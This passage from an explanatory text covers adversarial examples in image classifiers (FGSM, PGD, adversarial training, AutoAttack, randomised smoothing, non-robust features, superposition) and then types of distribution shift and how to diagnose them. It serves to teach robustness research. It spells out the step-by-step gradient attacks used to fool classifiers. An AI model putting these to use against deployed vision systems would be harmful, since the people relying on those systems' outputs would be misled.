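However, the theorem is about the noisy copies, and an attacker normally starts from the clean image. A classifier could be wrong only on images more than 38.96 away from the original. The lengths of the noise vectors cluster around 38.80, and about 1% of them exceed 38.96, so this classifier also has a 1% error rate in noise. A typical noisy copy is only 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires. But the clean image is 38.96 from the nearest error, so no small perturbation of it succeeds. Conversely, a tiny pocket of errors right next to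 the clean image would let a small perturbation succeed but would hardly ever show up in random noise.

Real networks depart from the linear prediction in both directions, though less dramatically. For one photograph of a panda, the errors in noise predicted an image classified as a "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. Another attack found an image classified as an indri, a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. In contrast, one network trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits became more robust to small perturbations without making fewer errors in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to its departure from linearity. The error rate in noise is a good rough guide to how vulnerable an ordinary network is, but it can't replace testing the network with an attack.

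### How attackers find it

Training a network means computing how the loss changes with each weight and adjusting the weights to lower it. An attacker does the same computation for each pixel, leaves the weights alone, and changes the pixels to raise the loss. Let L(x) be the loss on image x with its correct label and gᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel value i. For a small perturbation,

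L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

If each δᵢ has to stay between −ε and ε, the sum is largest when every pixel moves as far as it may in the direction that raises the loss:

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ)

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014. It raises the loss by about ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|. With random signs, most of the contributions would cancel, and if the gradients all had the same size, the typical change would be √n times smaller, or 388 times smaller for the 224 × 224 image.

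The approximation is good only near x, so a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made standard, takes many small steps:

1. Start from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than ε from where it started, set it back to the limit.
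4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 10 to 100 times, and perhaps try again from other starting points.

The update is x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L(x))), where Π is the resetting in step 3. For an ℓ₂ limit, the attacker follows the gradient instead of its signs and shortens the perturbation if it exceeds the limit.

### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training uses the attack to produce training examples. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, write its aim as

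min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. For each batch of training images, the developer runs an attack such as PGD against the current network, computes the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels, and updates the weights to lower that loss. Then the next batch needs new attacks, because the network has changed. With a ten-step attack, each update costs roughly eleven times as much as in ordinary training.

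Nobody can exactly solve the inner problem of finding the worst perturbation for a large network. PGD finds a bad perturbation but not necessarily the worst, so the trained network may still make errors that the attack missed. The quality of the attack used in training therefore matters. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on single-step attacks, and Mądry and colleagues got much stronger defences by training on PGD attacks.

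A later method, TRADES, splits the loss in two:

loss = cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

The cross-entropy rewards correct answers on clean images. The KL term, a measure of how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, penalises predictions that change under attack. β sets the balance between them. Raising β doesn't always make a model more robust. When Wu, Song and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6 for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while accuracy under attack stayed at about 71% (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025).

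The amount of training data seems to matter much more. When Wu and colleagues trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images, their model correctly classified 77.2% of clean test images and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack with a max-norm limit of 8/255. When 90% of the training images came from an image generator, those figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%.

Unexpectedly, most of the robustness an encoder gains from adversarial training can come from its earliest layers. Nie and colleagues replaced the layers of an ordinary CLIP image encoder, one after another, with those of a version fine-tuned on adversarial examples. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, the ordinary encoder had 0% accuracy under attack at 4/255. Replacing just the embedding layer, which first turns patches of pixels into vectors, raised this to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention part of the first block raised it to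 80.7%, and replacing later layers added little.

The new embedding layer responds more to broad shapes and less to fine detail, where adversarial perturbations tend to be. The new attention layer hardly responds to the image. Its outputs for a plain white picture and for random photographs had an average similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in the ordinary encoder. So at least part of this robustness comes from being insensitive to the input, and the tradeoff is that clean accuracy on ImageNet fell as the early layers were inserted.

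### Why weak attacks mislead

"Robust accuracy" normally means the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a particular attack. The true worst-case accuracy can only be the same or lower. If an attack fails, the tester can't tell from this alone whether the classifier is robust or the attack is poor.

Many published defences seemed to work only because they were tested with weak attacks. Some compressed each image as a JPEG or resized it at random before classification, which can make the gradient vanish or become unreliable. PGD relies on the gradient, so it can then miss errors that still exist. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that other researchers had already broken and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A lack of improvement in noise is therefore a warning sign that is easy to check for in a new defence, though the digit classifier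 above failed this check and still resisted small perturbations.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports a face classifier with 95.0% accuracy on clean images. With perturbations limited to a max-norm of 0.031, or about 8/255, its accuracy was 88.8% under an attack called Square but 0.9% under two gradient-based attacks, and no image was classified correctly under all the attacks. Testing with Square alone would have made the classifier look exceptionally robust.

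AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which targets particular wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square, makes random changes to square patches and needs only the network's outputs, so it works without gradients. Testers don't have to tune the attacks, so they can't accidentally make a defence look good by tuning them badly.

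RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on models for a few fixed combinations of dataset, norm and perturbation limit. It excludes defences that have zero gradients, randomise their predictions or run an optimisation inside the classifier, because a standard attack can't reliably measure their robustness. Developers may also be tempted to build defences that resist only a fixed attack, so RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a particular defence. It aims to show the best known estimate of each model's robustness.

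The table lists the leaders in July 2026, as reported in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). All four use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that removes small variations in the features of an adversarially trained network.

| Dataset and limit | Architecture | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
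| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

These are leaderboard records, and the newest entry dates from 2024. Wu and colleagues' best transformer comes very close to the record on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 75.0% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy of 95.8% is higher than that of all 98 models on the leaderboard for this setting. The highest robust accuracy Wu and colleagues had found on that leaderboard before their model was 71.1%.

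The last column somewhat overstates how much clean accuracy is lost through adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also have different architectures and often more training data. Bunzel therefore compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 3.5 points with the ℓ₂ limit and 7.6 with the max-norm limit. It was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these matches are approximate. With exact matches alone, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points, which is still the largest.

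### Guarantees instead of attacks

An attack can prove that a classifier is vulnerable but never that it is safe. Certification works from the other side, with a proof that no perturbation within the limit changes the prediction. Randomised smoothing is a way to do this for large networks. The developer turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier:

g(x) = the class that f predicts most often for x + η, where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

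Suppose f gives this class with probability p, which is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g's prediction stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ₂ length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, R is 0.233, the same number as before. A perturbation of x shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The region where f predicts the top class could have any shape, but a shift lowers that class's probability most when the region has a flat edge at right angles to the shift. Even then, a shift of length r leaves the top class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is above one half as long as r is less than R. A linear classifier has this flat edge, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

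The guarantee applies to g, not to f, and it ensures that the prediction is constant, though the prediction may still be wrong. To get a certified accuracy, testers count the labelled images that g classifies correctly with a large enough R. A classifier's true worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

The developer has to estimate p by running f on many noisy copies of the image, so the guarantee holds only with some chosen confidence. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if f assigns the same class to all of 100,000 copies, a developer who wants 99.9% confidence can conclude only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives an R of about 3.8σ. A larger σ gives a larger radius, but f then has to recognise noisier images. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy images classified 77.5% of test images correctly in noise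 with σ = 0.15, compared with 95% for an ordinary network on clean images.

Because of this cap, smoothing with Gaussian noise is poorly suited to max-norm limits. On a 224 × 224 image, a perturbation of 4/255 in every value has an ℓ₂ length of 6.1. Covering all such perturbations with 100,000 copies would require a σ of at least 1.6, which is more than the range from black to white.

### Features that predict well and break easily

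The geometry explains how a short perturbation can cross the boundary, but not what the perturbation changes in the representation or why a perturbation made for one network often works on another. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed an answer in 2019: many patterns in images do predict the label but are so faint that a small perturbation can make them indicate a different class. They called these patterns non-robust features. A feature is robust if it still indicates the correct class after the worst allowed perturbation. Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so it doesn't favor robust ones.

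By itself, this is close to circular, since it defines non-robust features by what attacks do to them. A relabelling experiment gives it content:

1. Train a classifier on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image that it gets right, draw a class at random and compute a small perturbation that makes the classifier predict that class.
3. Save the perturbed image with the drawn class as its label. To a person, the new collection looks like ordinary images with the wrong labels.
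4. Train a new classifier from scratch on this collection, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The drawn class is unrelated to what a person sees in the picture, so the new classifier can't learn anything about the true classes from the visible content. If it does better than chance on ordinary images, the perturbations must contain patterns that real images of those classes also have. Such patterns would also explain why attacks carry over between networks, because networks trained on similar data would learn the same faint patterns.

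Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images, with perturbations of at most 4/255. The new classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 59.2% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%. It was also above chance on the other three sets.

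They also trained networks with TRADES, to see how well a classifier does when it has to rely mainly on robust features. These networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the others fell to practically zero. But they were 2 to 12 points less accurate on clean images. Balanced accuracy dropped from 88.6% to 76.1% on tissue slides and from 82.9% to 72.6% on retinal scans. The TRADES networks did better than ordinary networks on corrupted images in most of the datasets.

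The relabelling result is hard to explain if adversarial perturbations are just meaningless noise that fools one network. It is weaker evidence of how much ordinary networks depend on non-robust features. Adversarial training changes more than which features a network uses, so the lost accuracy doesn't measure exactly how much non-robust features contribute. A perturbation may also contain a faint version of a feature that people could see if it were stronger, and the new classifier could learn from that. Mouton and colleagues used one architecture and images of only 32 × 32 pixels. They expect similar results at higher resolution but have not shown them.

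### Features that share directions

A newer explanation concerns how the network stores its features rather than which features the data offer. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. ResNet-18, for instance, reads scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from a representation of 512 numbers. At most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, so some of the class directions have to overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write what the network reads along the direction vⱼ of feature j, which has length 1, as

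readout of j = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aᵢ is how strongly feature i is present. The sum is interference from the other features. In an ordinary image most features are absent, so the interference is small, and the network can learn to ignore it.

An attacker can raise many features slightly at once. Suppose 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.2, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.05. Each adds 0.01 to the readout of j, so together they add 1.0. If every feature has its own input, this perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.5. A perturbation of the same length applied to feature j alone would add only 0.5, and it would also be real evidence for j.

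The evidence is strongest in small artificial networks. Stevinson and colleagues set a task where each input value counts as evidence for one class and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore recompute the correct answer after any perturbation. Their networks had to squeeze the inputs into fewer dimensions than there were classes. In such a network, the ℓ₂ perturbation that moves the decision fastest from class j to class k is

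δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where W is the matrix that turns inputs into the representation, and wⱼ and wₖ are the class directions of the head. PGD found almost the same perturbations, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, their class directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Attacks also carried over from one network to another 98% of the time when the training data forced both into the same arrangement of directions, and 5% of the time when it left the arrangement free.

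In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and interference between features was about twice as strong in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

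These experiments show that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but it is much less clear whether it is the main cause in real image networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the head and checked whether overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would shift the scores of classes it wasn't aimed at. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The high correlation is partly due to the layer having only two dimensions, since any push towards one class then has to move the other scores in nearly the predicted way. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that adversarial robustness stayed low at every width. If overlap in the head were the main weakness, having ten dimensions for ten classes should have improved robustness.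 The overlap that matters could be in earlier layers, but the experiment didn't measure it there.

Researchers can't observe a real network's features directly, so they estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each representation from a few directions out of a large learned set. Gorton and Lewis found that such autoencoders rebuild the representations of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks more accurately, and took this as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but robust networks may keep less detail about the image, which would make their representations easier to rebuild whether or not features overlap. Nie and colleagues' attention layer, which gives nearly the same output for every image, shows that adversarial training can cause this loss of detail in at least one encoder.

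According to Shi and colleagues, Bereska and colleagues used a different measure and found in 2025 that adversarial training can instead increase the number of features. They estimated this number from how evenly activity spreads over an autoencoder's directions. The estimate rose for simple tasks on networks with spare capacity and fell when the task was hard or the network was small. Both measures depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the features, so neither is decisive.

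Superposition and non-robust features could both contribute to adversarial vulnerability. In Gorton and Lewis's interpretation of the relabelling experiment, a perturbation activates a mixture of useful features that happen to overlap with the target, and a new classifier can learn from that mixture. On this reading, the experiment shows that perturbations carry useful information, but not that the images contain a separate class of fragile patterns. Attacks also succeeded in Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, which contains no such patterns by design, so vulnerability doesn't require them. Measuring how much superposition contributes in practice would require reducing it in a real image network, keeping the size and training data the same, and attacking the result. Gorton and Lewis know of no method for doing that.

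## What can change between the training data and the data met in use?

When a classifier is used at a new hospital, the images and labels there follow a distribution Q(x, y) that may differ from the training distribution P(x, y). Any such difference is called distribution shift.

That definition is too broad to act on, because it leaves open which parts of the training data are still good evidence. Researchers therefore factor the joint distribution and assume that one factor has stayed the same. There are two ways to factor it:

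P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input. P(y) is the class proportions, and P(x|y) is what the inputs of each class look like. The standard types of shift are:

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays fixed. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input.)
- Label shift, or prior probability shift: P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays fixed.
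- Concept shift: P(y|x) changes. In its pure form, P(x) stays fixed.

### One example, three shifts

Suppose x is the amount of shadow on a chest X-ray, either low or high, and y = 1 means pneumonia. In the source data, half the images have high shadow, and the classifier predicts pneumonia for exactly those. It classifies 90% of the low-shadow images and 80% of the high-shadow images correctly, so its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 85%.

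| | Source | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(high) | 0.50 | **0.80** | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| P(y=1\|low) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| P(y=1\|high) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 | **0.40** |
| P(y=1) | 0.45 | 0.66 | **0.20** | 0.25 |
| P(high\|y=1) | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| P(high\|y=0) | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 82% | 83.2% | 65% |

The bold figures were changed by hand, and the rest follow from them. Under covariate shift, accuracy falls by three points only because high images are harder. The classifier still gives the best possible answer for each input.

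Under label shift, pneumonia becomes rarer, but sick and healthy patients look as they did before. Bayes' rule gives

P(y=1|high) = (0.20 × 0.889) / (0.20 × 0.889 + 0.80 × 0.182) = 0.55

Accuracy barely changes, but the classifier's pneumonia predictions are now right 55% of the time instead of 80%, which is a large change for the people using it. If the share of patients with pneumonia fell below 17%, the most accurate rule would be never to predict pneumonia.

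Concept shift reduces accuracy the most in this example and is the hardest to notice. Half the images still have high shadow, so anyone monitoring only the images would see nothing unusual while accuracy fell to 65%. Predicting "healthy" for everyone would now be more accurate, at 75%.

P(y) changes in all three cases. In the table, covariate shift raises the share of a hospital's patients with pneumonia from 45% to 66%. The hospital might mistake this for label shift, which would require P(x|y) to stay fixed, but P(x|y) has changed too. Each name is an assumption about what has stayed fixed, so observing that some quantity changed isn't enough to choose among them.

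### Which way the causes run

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines covariate shift only for problems in which the inputs cause the label, and prior probability shift only for problems in which the label causes the inputs. Its example of inputs causing the label is credit card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In medical diagnosis, the label causes the inputs because the disease causes the symptoms.

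The reason for this restriction is that some changes are more likely to happen than others, even though the arithmetic in the table works whatever causes what. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how the cause is distributed, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. P(cause) and P(effect|cause) can therefore change one at a time. P(effect) and P(cause|effect) each depend on both the mechanism and the distribution of the cause, so a single event will usually change both.

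In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey considers a model that predicts lung cancer within five years from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but ignoring passive smoking, as Storkey does, the risk for a person with given habits should stay the same, so covariate shift is a natural assumption. Pneumonia, by contrast, causes the changes seen on an X-ray, so an outbreak changes P(y|x). Storkey warns that a model of P(y|x) can do well on ordinary test data in either case. Good clean accuracy is therefore no evidence that P(y|x) will stay the same under a shift.

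If the independence assumption holds and the inputs are causes, P(x) contains no information about P(y|x), so extra unlabelled inputs shouldn't improve a model. They might help if the inputs are effects. Schölkopf and colleagues tested this by re-analysing published experiments on semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled examples to labelled ones. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven regression datasets where they judged that the label caused some of the inputs, and usually made little difference on nine where the inputs were the causes. This supports the assumption, though the collection is small and the causal directions are the researchers' own judgements. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf recalled noticing that classifiers more often seemed to predict causes from effects, the direction in which covariate shift is the less natural assumption.

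The causal direction between inputs and labels can be debatable even for a simple task. Schölkopf and colleagues treat handwritten digits as a case of labels causing inputs, because the intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* that in computer vision people construct the label from the image, which suggests the opposite direction. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the label is the digit the writer intended in the first and the digit an annotator read in the second. An X-ray label could likewise come from a laboratory test or from a radiologist looking at the image.

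Sometimes the direction makes no difference. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, points out that covariate shift and label shift can hold together if the input fully determines the label. If high shadow always meant pneumonia and low shadow never did, an outbreak would leave both P(y|x) and P(x|y) unchanged. The "only" in Moreno-Torres and colleagues' definitions therefore seems too strict for clear photographs of cats and dogs, though it matters much more for ambiguous X-rays.

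### Why no method works without an assumption

*Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which the photographs shown to a cat-and-dog classifier stay the same, but everything people used to call a cat is now called a dog, and vice versa. No number of unlabelled photographs can reveal this change.

With two classes, this implies that no method that learns from labelled source data and unlabelled target data can guarantee target accuracy above 50% both with and without the label flip. The method receives the same data in both cases, so it produces the same classifier f. If f has accuracy a without the flip, it has accuracy 1 − a with it, and one of these is at most 50%.

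Changes more ordinary than a flip of all the labels can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose the share of X-rays with high shadow falls from 50% to 32.3%. The label shift in the table has this effect, but a covariate shift to P(high) = 0.323 would produce the same images. Under the covariate shift, P(y=1|high) would still be 0.80 and accuracy would rise to 86.8%, whereas the label shift lowers it to 83.2%. To tell which shift occurred, the hospital needs some labels or outside knowledge, for instance that an outbreak has ended or that doctors now refer milder cases.

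With richer inputs, unlabelled target data can sometimes rule out label shift, because label shift requires Q(x) to be a mixture of the source's class distributions. They can never rule out covariate shift, which allows any Q(x). Even a few target labels are therefore very valuable, as Storkey also emphasises.

An assumption about the shift can also hold without being useful. Under covariate shift, P(y|x) is the same in training and in use for every x, but the training data reveal it only for the inputs they contain. *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates this with a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons. If the encoder gives cartoon cats and photographed cats similar vectors, the labels on the photographs can help classify the cartoons.

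Covariate shift can cause errors even where source and target overlap. Schölkopf and colleagues note that learning from finite data may favour simple functions that fit well where training inputs are common and badly elsewhere. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve may be accurate over most of the source's range but far off where the target's inputs lie. Storkey argues that a correct model of P(y|x) needs no adjustment, and that giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target mainly helps a simpler model fit the relevant region.

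### Where corruptions, attacks and subgroups fit

A corruption changes images but keeps their labels, so it counts as covariate shift as long as the corrupted images remain distinguishable. Suppose instead that an ageing detector records a quarter of all high shadows as low. P(y=1) stays at 0.45, but both P(y|x) and P(x|y) change. More sick patients now fall in the low group, so P(y=1|low) rises from 0.10 to 0.24 and P(high|y=1) falls from 0.89 to 0.67. Accuracy falls to 77.5%.

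Storkey's category of domain shift fits this case better. It assumes an underlying quantity x₀, here the true shadow, which nobody observes directly. The detector records x = F(x₀), and F changes. P(y|x₀) stays the same even though P(y|x) doesn't. The new hospital's scanner is also an example of domain shift.

Changes in subgroup proportions can also change P(y|x) even when no patient's risk has changed. Suppose three quarters of the source patients with high shadow are old, and that 90% of the old ones and 50% of the young ones have pneumonia. The overall proportion with pneumonia is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80. If only a quarter of the high-shadow patients at the new hospital are old, the proportion falls to 0.60. For a classifier whose only input is the shadow, this is concept shift. If age were also an input, it would be covariate shift. Storkey calls it source component shift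 when the mixture of groups changes but each group keeps its own distribution P(x, y|group).

Spurious correlations often come from how people collect the data. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease mainly of older men. Because healthy older men were hard to recruit, it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, without learning anything about the disease. The chapter calls this extreme covariate shift, but it doesn't meet the strict definition because P(y|x) changes too. Practically every older man in the training data was sick, while many in ordinary use would be healthy. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat biased selection as a cause of shift rather than a type. Selection that depends only on x can produce covariate shift, selection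 that depends only on y can produce label shift, and selection that depends on both can produce any of the three.

Whether a broken correlation counts as covariate shift or concept shift can also depend on the representation. Suppose most boats in the training images are on water, but images of boats in car parks are more common in use. The whole image still shows a boat, so P(y|x) is unchanged and the shift is covariate shift. But if the encoder has kept mainly the background, the probability of "boat" given the representation z has changed, which is concept shift.

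Adversarial perturbations fit the three definitions worst, because the definitions assume Q is fixed before anyone chooses a model, whereas an attacker builds the altered images for a particular classifier f. If the developer replaces f, the attacker targets the replacement and Q changes again. A sample of attacked images, unlike a sample of images from a new hospital, is therefore a poor guide to what the next model will face. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, discussing spam filters and network intrusion, conclude that an adversary can introduce any kind of shift.

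### The same names for different things

Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their paper largely because researchers were using terms inconsistently. Some used "concept drift" for any difference between training and test data. One earlier paper defined covariate shift by a change in P(y|x), which the usual definition rules out, and another contained two definitions that weren't equivalent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues' own conclusion mistakenly says that P(y|x) stays fixed under prior probability shift, whereas their formal definition correctly fixes P(x|y).

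Their definition of concept shift also depends on the causal direction. If the inputs cause the label, P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays fixed. If the label causes the inputs, P(x|y) changes while P(y) stays fixed. The ageing detector therefore counts as concept shift, even though the definition of pneumonia has not changed. *Environment and Distribution Shift* uses the term for changes in the definitions of the labels, as when diagnostic criteria for mental illness change or the names for soft drinks vary across the United States.

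*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept shift" and "semantic shift" for classes that appear only at test time, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs is given a picture of a fox. The paper formally defines this as a change in P(y|x), but the fox is a different problem from a revised diagnosis, because no cats or dogs have been relabelled. One could also describe the fox as an extreme label shift, in which the proportion of foxes rises from zero and the other classes look the same as before. In practice, the classifier needs to detect that none of its classes applies, whereas after a revised diagnosis it needs to give different answers from the same list.

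Terminology is also inconsistent in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) found that researchers use "distributional shift" for several different mismatches, some of which arise just because the system has learned a new way to act. They recommend naming the component that changed, such as the starting conditions, the observations or the rewards, but leave open how to identify it when it isn't known in advance.

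### Finding out which shift occurred

With some labelled data from the target, a tester can measure the change in each factor. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, do this with a method called DetectShift. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over Q of log(Q/P), which is zero only if the distributions are equal. The divergence adds up along either factorisation:

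KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y)

where the conditional terms are averages over the target. The procedure is:

1. Pool labelled examples from source and target, and train a classifier to predict from x and y together which dataset each example came from. Its probabilities give an estimate of Q(x, y)/P(x, y).
2. Average the logarithm of this ratio over held-out target examples to estimate KL(x, y).
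3. Do the same with x alone and with y alone.
4. Subtract to get KL(y|x) and KL(x|y).
5. To test whether a value could be due to chance, compare it with values from data in which the change is absent. For most tests, this means shuffling which examples count as source and which as target. For P(y|x), it means replacing the target labels with random draws from an estimate of P(y|x).

Applied to the X-ray example, the formula gives these divergences:

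| | Total | P(x) | P(y\|x) | P(y) | P(x\|y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Label shift | 0.138 | 0.064 | 0.074 | 0.138 | 0 |
| Concept shift | 0.191 | 0 | 0.191 | 0.086 | 0.105 |

Each shift changes three of the four factors, and the factor that stays the same identifies the shift. Maia Polo and colleagues saw this pattern when they changed only the class proportions in two image collections and a set of product reviews. Once the change was large enough, their tests detected differences in P(x), P(y) and P(y|x) but not in P(x|y).

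They also compared MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with mixtures of MNIST and USPS, another such collection. The tests found changes in P(x) and P(x|y) but no evident change in P(y) or P(y|x), which suggests covariate shift. Correcting for it improved a classifier's predictions. Labels cause inputs in digit data, by Schölkopf and colleagues' reasoning, so this is a practical example of covariate shift in a case that the causal rule excludes. The result is somewhat tentative, since each dataset had only about 310 test images and a test can miss a small change. The method also assumes that every target example could have occurred in the source, which would be false if the target contained a new class.

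A large change in a distribution may do a given classifier no harm. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore divide up the loss of performance instead. P(y|x) and Q(y|x) can be compared only on inputs that occur in both datasets, so they define a shared distribution of inputs,

S(x) ∝ P(x)Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

which is large where both P(x) and Q(x) are large. They then go from source to target in three steps. They change the inputs from P(x) to S(x), then change the labels from P(y|x) to Q(y|x) while keeping S(x), and finally change the inputs from S(x) to Q(x). A drop in the last step means that the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

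For the label shift in the X-ray example, accuracy goes from 85.0% to 85.9%, then to 79.8%, then to 83.2%. The decomposition attributes the fall to the change in P(y|x), partly offset by the changes in the inputs. The arithmetic is correct, but a hospital could wrongly conclude that the diagnostic criterion had changed. Cai and colleagues note that one can measure label shift by putting the label in the place of x, and the whole drop would then count as a change in class proportions. A tester still has to decide which factorisation makes sense.

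They tested the method on census data by creating shifts with known causes. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia, without information on education, was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The decomposition correctly attributed a substantial part of the drop to a change in P(y|x), because people in Maryland tend to be more educated and education affects employment. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training data from Maryland. Another model was trained only on people aged 25 or under, and the method correctly attributed most of its drop in performance on the general population to unfamiliar inputs. Collecting training data on older people raised its accuracy from 66% to 73%.

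Cai and colleagues also applied the decomposition to a learned representation, z, in place of x. DANN, a domain adaptation method, trains an encoder so that the representations of source and target images are hard to tell apart. This doesn't ensure that images with similar representations have the same labels. On satellite images, DANN reduced the losses from changes in the distribution of z compared with ordinary training, but the losses from changes in P(y|z) were much larger, and DANN did no better overall.

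Changes in P(y|x) seem to be common in tabular data, where each input is a row of recorded facts such as age and occupation. Liu and colleagues applied Cai and colleagues' decomposition to 169 pairs of source and target, mostly different places, where accuracy fell by more than eight points. Changes in P(y|x) accounted for most of the drop in 80% of the pairs according to their introduction, and in 87.2% according to their detailed results. For example, when a model of income trained on data from California was tested on data from Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and changes in P(y|x) accounted for 89% of the drop. When a model of public health insurance coverage trained on data from 2010 was tested on data from 2017, accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and changes in P(y|x) accounted for only 13% of the drop.

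They suspect that missing inputs are the main reason, as with education in Maryland. Census records leave out many economic and political conditions that affect income and vary from place to place. A photograph usually contains most of what one needs to label it, so they expect large changes in P(y|x) to be rarer in vision, though their experiments cover only tabular data. The decomposition would count some label shift as a change in P(y|x), as it does in the X-ray example, so one can't tell from the figures how often the relation between causes and effects changed.

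## How is performance on naturally different data measured?

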